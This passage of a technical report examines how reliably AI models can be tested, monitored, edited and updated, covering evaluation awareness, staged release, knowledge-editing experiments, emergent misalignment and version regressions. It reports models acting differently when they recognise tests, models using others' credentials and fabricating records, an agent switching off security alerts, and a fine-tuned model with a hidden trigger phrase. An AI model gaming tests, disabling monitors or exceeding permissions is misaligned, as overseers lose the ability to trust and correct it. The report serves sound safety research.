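Tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 conversations cover 30 situations, each worded 100 ways, and the assistant treats every wording of a situation alike, the shop has effectively run 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

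Independence also matters when one model checks another. If each misses one fault in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli described a test of this idea in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than unrelated mistakes would explain. Two language models that learned from similar text may share even more mistakes.

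Finally, test results apply in use only if the system has stayed the same since testing. The shop may edit a prompt or policy page after the tests, even if the weights do not change. An assistant's earlier messages also become part of its input, so it may behave differently late in a long conversation, and tests of its first replies provide little evidence about its fiftieth.

### Models that recognise tests

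Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way in tests and in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and it recognised 90% of them, only 300 of the 3,000 clean tests would provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognised every test, the clean run would provide no bound.

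In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real conversations. They showed each model 746 records of both kinds and asked several questions about whether each was a test. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time. The two weakest models did so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model in the study did best.

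These figures probably overstate how often models recognise tests unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a supplier's own traffic. The researchers did not measure whether recognising a test changes what a model does.

Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is not a reliable alternative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights. It found patterns in every model's internal calculations that partly separated test prompts from real ones. On an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had recognised the test. The internal patterns also predicted very poorly which answers would mention a test.

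Evidence about the effect on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

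AI models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases but only 4.6–23.5% of the Codex cases.

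The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings. When they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they treated genuine warnings as attacks. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap may have other causes.

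Suppliers therefore cannot correct their test results by subtracting a standard amount. They could measure the effect of test recognition for each model, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, says Anthropic has not done so adequately for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's audit tools linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit records, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

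Anthropic took a more direct approach with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test, in an experiment quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look too safe. The same signals may instead help the model detect misuse, in which case they would also operate in real use.

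### Evidence from real use

A supplier can avoid artificial tests by releasing a model in stages and watching for failures. Suppose the first stage has 3,000 conversations, and each stage without failures is followed by one ten times as large. If a stage of n conversations has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the next stage, with 10n conversations, should produce at most about 30 failures on average. The supplier would reach a billion conversations in six steps, whereas going straight from 3,000 tests to a billion could cause a million failures.

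A team that releases a system in stages should expect to find failures along the way. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other knowledge would give a stage ten times as long as the last only a one in eleven chance of running without failure. Staged release therefore suits a refund assistant, whose owner can compensate 30 customers, much better than an aircraft, where a single failure may be unacceptable.

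Monitoring continues this process after full release. It uses real conversations, so evidence accumulates without anyone writing test cases. But it measures only the failures that people or software detect. For example, customers rarely report refunds they should not have received.

OpenAI combines monitoring, fixed tests and auditing agents, which are AI systems that search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that had used other people's credentials and fabricated records. Such findings show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the auditors deliberately look for inputs that cause failures.

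Monitoring can also fail along with the system. Infobae reports that a user told one of OpenAI's internal agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. Littlewood and Strigini recommended keeping safety monitors as independent as possible of the system they watch. Here, that would mean denying the agent permission to switch off its alerts.

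### Limits and proofs

Permissions of this kind limit the damage an undetected fault can do. The shop could use a few lines of ordinary code to block any refund larger than the purchase price. The model might still wrongly approve refunds, but no single mistake could cost more than the purchase price.

The two parts can also be more reliable together than either alone. If the model requests an excessive refund in at most one conversation in 1,000, and the code lets through at most one such request in 10,000, customers will receive excessive refunds in at most one conversation in ten million. This holds only if the shop tested the code on the kinds of request the model makes. The code cannot check whether the headphones crackle, so some errors of judgement will remain.

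A mathematical proof would go further than tests by covering inputs that nobody has tried. Sometimes a computer can try every possible input, as with the 3,481 sums in Yip and colleagues' small network. It could not do this for a chatbot, because a 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms.

For some networks, a computer can instead check a whole range of inputs at once. In one type of network, each neuron passes its value on unless the value is negative, in which case it outputs zero. For a given combination of neurons passing values on and neurons outputting zero, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the computer can calculate its worst value over the range. Such a check could show, for example, that a lending network never lowers an applicant's score when income rises.

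The number of combinations makes this difficult. Ten such neurons have up to 1,024 patterns of passing and blocking, while 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verification program can rule out many of these patterns by calculating the range of values that can reach each neuron. For example, if a neuron's value is negative throughout its range, the program can ignore every pattern in which that neuron passes its value on.

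Proof also requires an exact statement of what the system should do. Nobody has a formula for "wrongly refuses a refund" that covers every possible message. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only when engineers design the system for it. The shop will therefore find it easier to prove that its refund code respects the price limit than to prove anything useful about the assistant's replies.

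### What an update does to the evidence

Littlewood and Strigini were especially wary of repairs. A failed repair may leave the original fault in place or introduce a worse one, and they saw no limit to how much worse. They could see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without failure. Passing the tests that exposed the original fault is weaker evidence, because the team made the repair to pass them.

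A good record of past updates helps somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer who knows nothing else should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a supplier's last 18 updates all met the required standard, the next one has a 95% chance of doing so. That chance is the same even if the previous version handled a billion conversations perfectly. The calculation assumes that the updates are similar, which an entirely new model may not be.

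Frequent updates limit how much evidence can be gathered about each version. If the shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and changes every 30 days, each version handles 300,000. Even if none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be no lower than one in 100,000. A supplier with more users can gather evidence faster, so it can update more often without weakening the bound.

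Some evidence about the old version can carry over to the new one if the supplier compares the two. Every failure of the new version is either one the old version shared or one the update introduced. Suppose the old version's record puts an upper bound of 1 in 10 million on its failure rate, and 30,000 fresh comparisons reveal no new failures. The comparisons limit the rate of new failures to 1 in 10,000, so the bound for the new version is also about 1 in 10,000. The comparisons may still save work, because people need to judge only the cases where the two versions decide differently.

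When the bank's clerk adds a rule for self-employed applicants, the clerk can confirm by inspection that nobody else's score can change, so all the existing evidence about employed applicants remains valid. After fine-tuning a language model, the supplier usually has no such guarantee for any group of users and has to test samples from every group again. Rollback avoids this retesting because it restores the older version's behaviour, so the older version's test results apply again, provided that the surrounding software and the customers' questions have not changed.

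## Experiments that repair a model by changing its weights

Knowledge editing is meant to replace a single fact in a model's weights without changing any other answer. It is a language model's closest equivalent to the one line that the bank's clerk adds to the scorecard. Experiments on it therefore show fairly directly whether a patch to the weights can change only what it was meant to change.

### How to change one fact

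Suppose a model completes "The latest model of iPhone is" with "iPhone 16", an example that Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, use, and its maintainers want "iPhone 17". Many editing researchers use an approach called locate-then-edit. It treats certain blocks of weights as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers representing the subject goes in and a list representing a fact about it comes out. The approach has six steps:

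1. Write the fact as a subject (iPhone), a relation (latest model) and an object (iPhone 17).
2. Locate the weights that matter most for the answer. One way is to disturb the model's internal calculations, restore them piece by piece and note which pieces bring the old answer back.
3. Record the list of numbers, k, that enters the chosen block of weights, W, when the model reads the last part of the subject.
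4. Search for an output list, v, that would make "iPhone 17" the most likely answer.
5. Calculate a change to the weights, Δ, that turns k into v and barely affects a large sample of other inputs.
6. Add Δ to W.

The fifth step is a least-squares problem. MEMIT, a widely used method, chooses the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)k − v‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²,

where K₀ contains the inputs whose outputs should stay the same. The first term penalises missing the new fact and the second penalises disturbing old ones. With r = v − Wk, the solution is

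Δ = r kᵀ(kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

ROME, an earlier method, requires an exact match for the new fact. AlphaEdit allows only changes that have almost no effect on the sampled inputs.

The formula also shows how an edit can affect other outputs. For any input, the output changes by r multiplied by a number that depends on how much that input overlaps with the edited one. This number is close to 1 for the edited fact and should be 0 for everything else, but is rarely exactly 0. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated output by 2% of the intended change. After 1,000 edits, the shifts add up to 20 times the intended change if they all point the same way, or about 0.6 times if they are at right angles to each other (√1,000 × 0.02 ≈ 0.63).

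Cao and colleagues call this build-up "superimposed noise". They measured it while repeatedly editing two models, and the edits' success rate fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Their remedy pushes each new change towards a right angle with the earlier ones. Because of this threshold, a maintenance team can't infer from a long run of successful edits that the next hundred will be safe.

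### Four tests of an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by some or all of four tests. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model name Ann Lee as the head of a company called Acme.

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer to the original question | "The head of Acme is…" |
| Generalisation | It gives the new answer to a reworded question | "Who runs Acme?" |
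| Locality | Answers to unrelated questions stay the same | "Who runs Acme's rival?" |
| Portability | It can draw conclusions from the new fact | "Which company does Ann Lee run?" |

Locality is a test for negative flips. Portability matters most for repairs like the shop's, because a refund rule is useful only if the assistant applies it to cases that nobody listed.

Scores also depend on how researchers collect the model's answers. For each word of the answer, many earlier studies gave the model the correct words up to that point and checked whether it produced the next one. Users don't supply part of the correct answer, so this method can make an edit look better than it is.

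### One edit and many edits

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models wrote whole answers unaided, and a larger language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. It agreed with human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases. Two of the datasets, ZsRE and a set drawn from Wikidata, contain single facts, and a third, ELKEN, describes events that change several facts at once.

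The researchers tested nine methods that change a model's weights or add new ones, and two that store corrections elsewhere. One of those two, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), is a simple form of retrieval that keeps each new fact as text. The other, GRACE, stores corrections to the model's internal calculations.

In single editing, the researchers tested each edit on a fresh copy of the model. In sequential editing, they applied each edit on top of all the previous ones, as a real maintenance team would. The table gives results on ZsRE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The averages are percentages across all four tests.

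| Method | Average, single edits | Average, sequential edits | Reliability, sequential | Portability, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.47 | 6.47 | 3.00 | 4.36 |
| ROME | 24.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| MEND | 25.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 22.35 | 24.16 | 46.00 | 7.62 |
| GRACE | 13.38 | 15.13 | 38.00 | 4.03 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 56.59 | 60.19 | 90.00 | 45.26 |

MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes. It and ROME were among the better weight-changing methods for single edits, but both made the model unusable as edits accumulated. With AlphaEdit the model still worked, but it could rarely draw conclusions from the facts it had learned to repeat. The scores appear to come from only 100 facts, so AlphaEdit's improvement from 22.35 to 24.16 could easily be chance. The gap between AlphaEdit and retrieval is too large to be chance.

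The locality score in this table is the percentage of unrelated questions answered correctly, and the unedited model got only 15.5% of them right. A method that scored 100% on the other three tests and left everything else unchanged would therefore average about 79%. Retrieval's 60% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

The number of edits a model survived varied greatly. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues measured what share of the edited facts the model still gave correctly:

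| Sequential edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |

After 50 edits with ROME, only one of the edited facts held, compared with about 40 expected from its single-edit success rate. Counting only those 39 or so lost edits, ROME caused about 0.8 regressions per fix. MEMIT showed little decline after 500 edits but had failed completely by 1,000.

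Some edits damaged mathematical ability as well as factual knowledge. The DeepSeek model averaged 53.47% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing. Ten ROME edits reduced this to 50.73%, and 100 reduced it to zero. After 100 AlphaEdit edits the average was still 53.12%, so changing weights does not inevitably harm unrelated abilities. But AlphaEdit's performance depended heavily on the model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored close to zero after sequential edits with both settings the researchers tried.

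Models that reason in writing could also reject an edited fact as they reasoned. One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a deliberately false claim. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then rejected that answer and settled on Clovis I. The edit had changed the model's first answer but not the other associations it used to check that answer.

### What retrieval gains and costs

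Retrieval beat every weight-changing method on the four-test average in each comparison of sequential edits. It also suits maintenance because a person can read the stored facts, see when each was added and delete any that turn out to be wrong. Undoing one of 500 weight edits is harder, because methods that build on earlier edits calculate each change from weights those edits have already altered.

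Retrieval still has side effects. In a stricter check by Ren and colleagues, the retrieval system reproduced the unedited model's exact answer to unrelated questions 46% of the time after sequential edits, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit and 100% for GRACE. Different wording doesn't necessarily change the answer, but someone has to check. Retrieval also slows every answer slightly because the system has to search its store and read a longer input, whereas a weight edit takes time only once.

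Even with retrieval, the DeepSeek model failed more than half of the portability questions. The shop's assistant could similarly find the right policy page and still misapply it. The event experiments may also have favoured retrieval, because it received the original description of each event, while the weight-changing methods received separate facts that another model had extracted from that description.

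### A proposed explanation for the collapse

Ren and colleagues suggest that edits do most damage where a model's internal signals are normally faint. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turns its input into a list of 4,096 numbers. If researchers run many texts through the model, they can find the directions in which these lists vary most and least. A quantity σ, the singular value, measures the total variation along each direction. For n texts, the typical variation is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the list by c along that direction, its relative size is

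R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n |c| / σ.

For example, with n = 10,000 texts (√n = 100), an edit might shift the list by c = 0.001. In a faint direction with σ = 0.05, the typical variation is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, so R = 0.001/0.0005 = 2, meaning the edit is twice as large as the typical variation. In a strong direction with σ = 500, the typical variation is 5, so R = 0.0002. If 100 such edits all shifted the list the same way along the faint direction, R would rise from 2 to 200.

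The contrast is much greater in real models. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction had a σ more than 100 million times that of the weakest. R can be calculated with arithmetic, but its link to behaviour has to be tested. As R grew during sequential editing with ROME, scores on all four tests fell, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. These correlations are weaker support for the link than they seem, because R and the damage both increase with the number of edits and would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

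Comparisons between methods support the theory even less. After one edit to the same model, R exceeded 1 in nearly all 4,096 directions for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, yet only AlphaEdit lasted beyond 1,000 edits. With MEND, R exceeded 1 in at most 14 directions at the layers measured, and the model had collapsed by the tenth edit. A maintenance team therefore cannot use R after a single edit to determine which method is safe. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a large R does not by itself imply a failure in behaviour, and call their theory a "falsifiable hypothesis".

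### Stable editing over thousands of changes

Other researchers report that models can keep working after far more edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that MEMIT works much better when it calculates thousands of edits together than when it adds them one by one. The paper derives an update rule that produces the same weights either way, by keeping a running summary of all the inputs edited so far and using it to calculate the new weights after each edit.

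Under the paper's assumptions, the size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones. If the method protects earlier edits but doesn't otherwise account for them, growth is at most logarithmic. With the new rule, the size stays below a fixed limit. The exact match with a joint calculation holds when the edits affect one layer, or several layers with independent targets.

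Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits one at a time. On Qwen3-8B and a dataset called CounterFact, their version of MEMIT gave these results, in percent:

| Sequential edits | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the directions in a model's weights by strength. The strongest few, with 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover about 63% of a Llama 3 model's performance on language tests. Random changes to strong directions did the most harm, and changes of the same size to weak ones did little. Their method, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that would change the strong directions.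 Models edited with it kept an average of 86.34% of their general ability after 10,000 edits, and the researchers also reported better results after 20,000 edits than with methods without REVIVE.

Zhang and colleagues found the greatest fragility in strong directions in the model's weights, whereas Ren and colleagues found it in weak directions in the signals that pass through the model. These results appear to conflict, but they are measurements of different things. Even so, the success of REVIVE suggests that a change can be large compared with a faint signal without doing much harm.

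The teams also measured different kinds of success:

| | Ren and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | Over 1,000 edits | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Edits per update | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Measure of a successful edit | A freely written answer with the right meaning | The target answer gets the highest probability | Standard benchmark scores |
| Conclusions drawn from new facts | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |

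The number of edits per update matters because applying 10,000 edits in groups of 100 changes the weights only 100 times. AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits when Liu and colleagues applied them one at a time, but lasted until about 8,000 in the experiment with groups of 100.

Even when most edits succeed, they can also damage a model's answers about other facts. Before editing, Llama 3 scored 89.73% on CounterFact's questions about neighbouring facts. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, it scored 48.11% without REVIVE and 62.17% with it, so the protected model still lost much of its original accuracy. Liu and colleagues' locality scores are harder to interpret because even an unedited model can score low on such tests. Llama 3 scored 31.83% on the ZsRE version before any edits.

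The newer methods therefore show that repeated weight edits need not destroy a model. They have not yet been shown to update the facts that follow from an edit while leaving neighbouring facts alone. Testing that would require running the newer methods through the four tests with freely written answers and comparing them with retrieval on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues say they did not use newer evaluation methods that cast doubt on the standard scores.

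### Fine-tuning with unintended effects

Fine-tuning is a more common way to change a model's weights than editing. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, compared the two on GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. By the end of a long series of edits, the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the affected layer had risen by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Fine-tuning never changed this sum by more than 0.27%.

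That figure does not show that fine-tuning preserves behaviour, because a total can stay constant while many individual weights change, and a small change may affect a wide range of answers.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model often wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and in some it argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

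In a control experiment, users asked for the same insecure code for a security class, and fine-tuning on those examples did not produce the hostile answers. A reviewer who checked only the assistant's side of the examples could not have told the two datasets apart. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so it would have passed ordinary tests.

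A change to one skill also altered the model's apparent values, which is an unusually broad form of the entanglement problem. This result is not typical of fine-tuning, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples. But a company could assemble a flawed dataset by accident, and it might test only the skill it was trying to improve.

Broad damage can be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. It also identified patterns in the model's internal calculations that controlled the misbehaviour and could help to predict it. A team with an earlier copy of the model can also go back to that copy. Either way, someone first has to notice the problem. The evidence that retraining worked comes from the questions the researchers asked, so a fault triggered by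 a phrase they don't know about could remain.

### Whether removed knowledge returns

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a trained model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. Common methods train the model to do badly on the unwanted material while preserving its performance elsewhere. A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information needed to produce it.

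Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, then asked it about the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. On those, the model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. Since the retraining did not supply the answers, most of the information must have survived in the weights.

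Unlearned knowledge may return even when nobody tries to recover it. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. Models treated with these methods retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and rounding their weights to four bits raised this to 83%. This is probably because the methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding can give many weights the same values they would have had without unlearning.

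A later, seemingly unrelated routine change can therefore cause a repair to fail. The supplier has to test the version it releases, after any rounding of the weights, and repeat the test whenever it fine-tunes the model. Suppressing an answer may be enough if the aim is only to stop ordinary users from seeing it, but it is not enough if other people can download the weights and train them further.

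### Automated repair

AI systems can now carry out some of this repair work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, which are AI agents that devise and test fixes, mitigated all ten failures they targeted. Such agents could greatly reduce the cost per fix.

Ten successes are encouraging but leave much uncertainty about how often such repairs work. If the ten failures were a random sample of those that suppliers face, the calculation used earlier for clean test runs would still allow repairs to fail about 26% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Mitigating a failure may also mean reducing it without removing it.

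Automation also makes independent tests more important. An agent can try far more repairs than a person, so it is more likely to find one that passes by luck. If each of 100 useless repairs has a 1% chance of passing a test, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. To guard against this, a supplier can hide some tests from the agent and run them only on the final candidate. Those tests also need to cover unrelated behaviour, because a repair chosen only for fixing the target failure may cause regressions elsewhere.

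### From small models to frontier systems

The editing experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, because these models have published weights and are small enough for researchers to run thousands of times. Outsiders cannot run the same experiments on the leading commercial models, whose weights are secret.

Small models are enough to show that a sequence of individually successful edits can destroy a model, and that a better calculation can prevent this. The algebra of an edit is also the same for a matrix of any size.

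Rates of damage are less likely to carry over to larger models. Larger models represent facts with longer lists of numbers, which can leave less overlap between facts. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, and quadrupling their length halves the overlap. Real facts are not random lists, so this only suggests that interference might fall with size. There was little sign of such a fall across the model sizes that Ren and colleagues tested. On Qwen3-14B, their largest model, ROME's reliability fell from 68.49% for single edits to 0.08% for sequential ones.

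A problem can also look milder in small models than in large ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment in several open models, but it was weaker in most of them than in GPT-4o.

Frontier suppliers also have options that these experiments leave out. They can combine many corrections into one round of training, mix in examples of the behaviour they want to keep, and discard any version that fails its tests. A business that rents such a model usually has no access to the weights, and at most can fine-tune through a service that the supplier controls. When a fact or policy changes, its practical choice is often between retrieval and a new prompt, and the experiments on small models give little evidence that changing the weights would work better.

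## Measurements of what breaks when one model version replaces another

When a supplier changes a language model's weights, businesses that rent the model usually receive a whole new version. Every weight may have changed, so experiments that edit single facts are a poor guide to what will break. Suppliers tend to report the new version's average score, which can rise while many individual answers get worse.

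### The negative flip rate

The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. Suppose the shop tests two versions of its assistant on 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one 860. If the negative flip rate is 6%, the new version breaks 48 of the 800 correct answers. It must also fix 108 of the old version's 200 mistakes, because 800 − 48 + 108 = 860. From the averages alone, the shop could tell only that fixes outnumber breaks by 60. The averages would be the same with 60 fixes and no breaks, or with 200 fixes and 140 breaks.

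*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language models. Both papers divide the number of breaks by all test items, which would turn the shop's 6% into 4.8%. Unless otherwise noted, the rates below are breaks divided by the old model's correct answers, because this shows more directly what existing users stand to lose.

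### Five updates of open models

Sheng and Lu (August 2026) compared old and new versions of models with published weights in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied five updates within model families, all between models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the old model was so much weaker that it gave few correct answers that the update could turn wrong. They tested the models on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

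The table shows results on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The number of repairs can be calculated from the number of breaks and the change in the total score.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers | Broken | Negative flip rate | Repaired (approx.) | Breaks per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | 428 | 0.85 |
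| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 29.1% | 259 | 1.07 |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 | 28.3% | 288 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 27.4% | 520 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 24.7% | 643 | 0.34 |

The flip rate barely varied, although the change in accuracy ranged from a small loss to a gain of 14 points. The better updates gained accuracy mostly by repairing more answers, and they broke nearly as many as the other updates did. The number of answers broken per answer repaired resembles r in the earlier upkeep calculation, but a new version is not a repair aimed at one fault, and nobody has to fix every answer it breaks.

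Guessing probably inflates these rates. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and most questions had ten options. If each of Llama 3's answers was either reliably correct or a random pick, about 230 of its 951 correct answers were lucky guesses, and a new version could easily get those questions wrong without any loss of knowledge.

On school mathematics problems, whose answers models can't easily guess, the flip rates were lower for all five updates. Four were between 2.6% and 8.1%, and Mistral's was 23.6%. On harder mathematics, Mistral's update broke 248 of the 449 answers that had been correct, or 55.2%, even though its overall score rose by 1.8 points. The rates for programming tasks were between 10% and 25%, but each is based on only 10 to 40 broken answers.

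### Upgrades, downgrades and the prompt

When they upgrade a model, many teams keep their prompt and change only the model's name in their code. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) tested this practice on a task where models grade how well a passage answers a search query. The study used successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and counted a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human's grade on a scale from 0 to 3. It tested two prompts. UMBRELA asks for the grade directly, while EXAM has the model check the passage against a list of questions and derives the grade from the results.

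Yu and colleagues report that upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with UMBRELA lost 6.7% of earlier correct judgements, while downgrading lost 21.8%. These must actually be percentages of all judgements, because the 15.1-point difference between them equals the newer model's advantage in accuracy. Of the judgements that were correct before the switch, the upgrade lost about 29% and the downgrade between 54% and 61%.

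The two directions differ because a downgrade breaks every answer that the upgrade repaired. In the shop's example, returning to the old version would break 108 of 860 correct answers, or 12.6%, compared with 6% for the upgrade. A downgrade from a more accurate model always has the higher flip rate, so the Llama result is not evidence of special fragility. It does show how many correct answers a rollback can break, even when rolling back is the right response to a serious fault, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

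Whether an update helped could depend on the prompt. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under the UMBRELA prompt, the share of exact matches fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. The update broke about half of the older model's correct judgements, and it broke roughly four judgements for each one it fixed. Under the EXAM prompt, the same update broke about a quarter of the correct judgements, but accuracy rose on both datasets.

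EXAM did not always make updates safer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.5% of all judgements broke with EXAM and 4.8% with UMBRELA. Yu and colleagues suggest that a slight change in a model can alter one step of the checklist and therefore the final grade. Small updates could be fairly safe. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash with UMBRELA broke only about 5% of correct judgements.

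To find out why judgements broke, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two versions' written reasoning in nearly 12,000 Gemini cases. With UMBRELA, it attributed 31% of the breaks to the newer version giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. With EXAM, it found that in 18% of breaks the reasoning was sound but the grade contradicted it. People checked only 50 of these diagnoses, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its grade.

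### Flips without any update

A model can appear to flip when nothing has changed. If it answers a question correctly with probability q each time, the chance of a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next is

q(1 − q).

Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly refuses the headphones refund in three runs out of ten, so q is 0.7. If the engineers run the conversation once before and once after a change that has no effect, they have a 21% chance of seeing a break and a 21% chance of seeing a repair.

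Sheng and Lu removed this randomness by making each model always choose the most likely next word. The answers are then repeatable, but a tiny shift in the probabilities can change an answer. A much larger shift goes unnoticed if the most likely answer stays the same.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured both problems by asking Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, with some randomness in the answers. In a separate comparison with one answer per question and no randomness, 329 answers switched between right and wrong. For 83 of these (25%), the repeated runs showed no reliable change. The repeated runs showed a reliable change on 425 questions, and the single-answer comparison failed to detect 179 of them.

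The share of apparent flips caused by noise may be higher than 25%. Cacioli counted a shift of two or more correct answers out of ten as reliable for this pair. An unchanged model that gets a question right half the time would shift by that much in about half of all repeat comparisons. However, about 71% of the changes he counted were shifts of at least four answers in ten, which would happen by chance only about 12% of the time for such a question. The paper also gives conflicting totals for reliably changed questions, 426 and 591, so its exact rates are uncertain.

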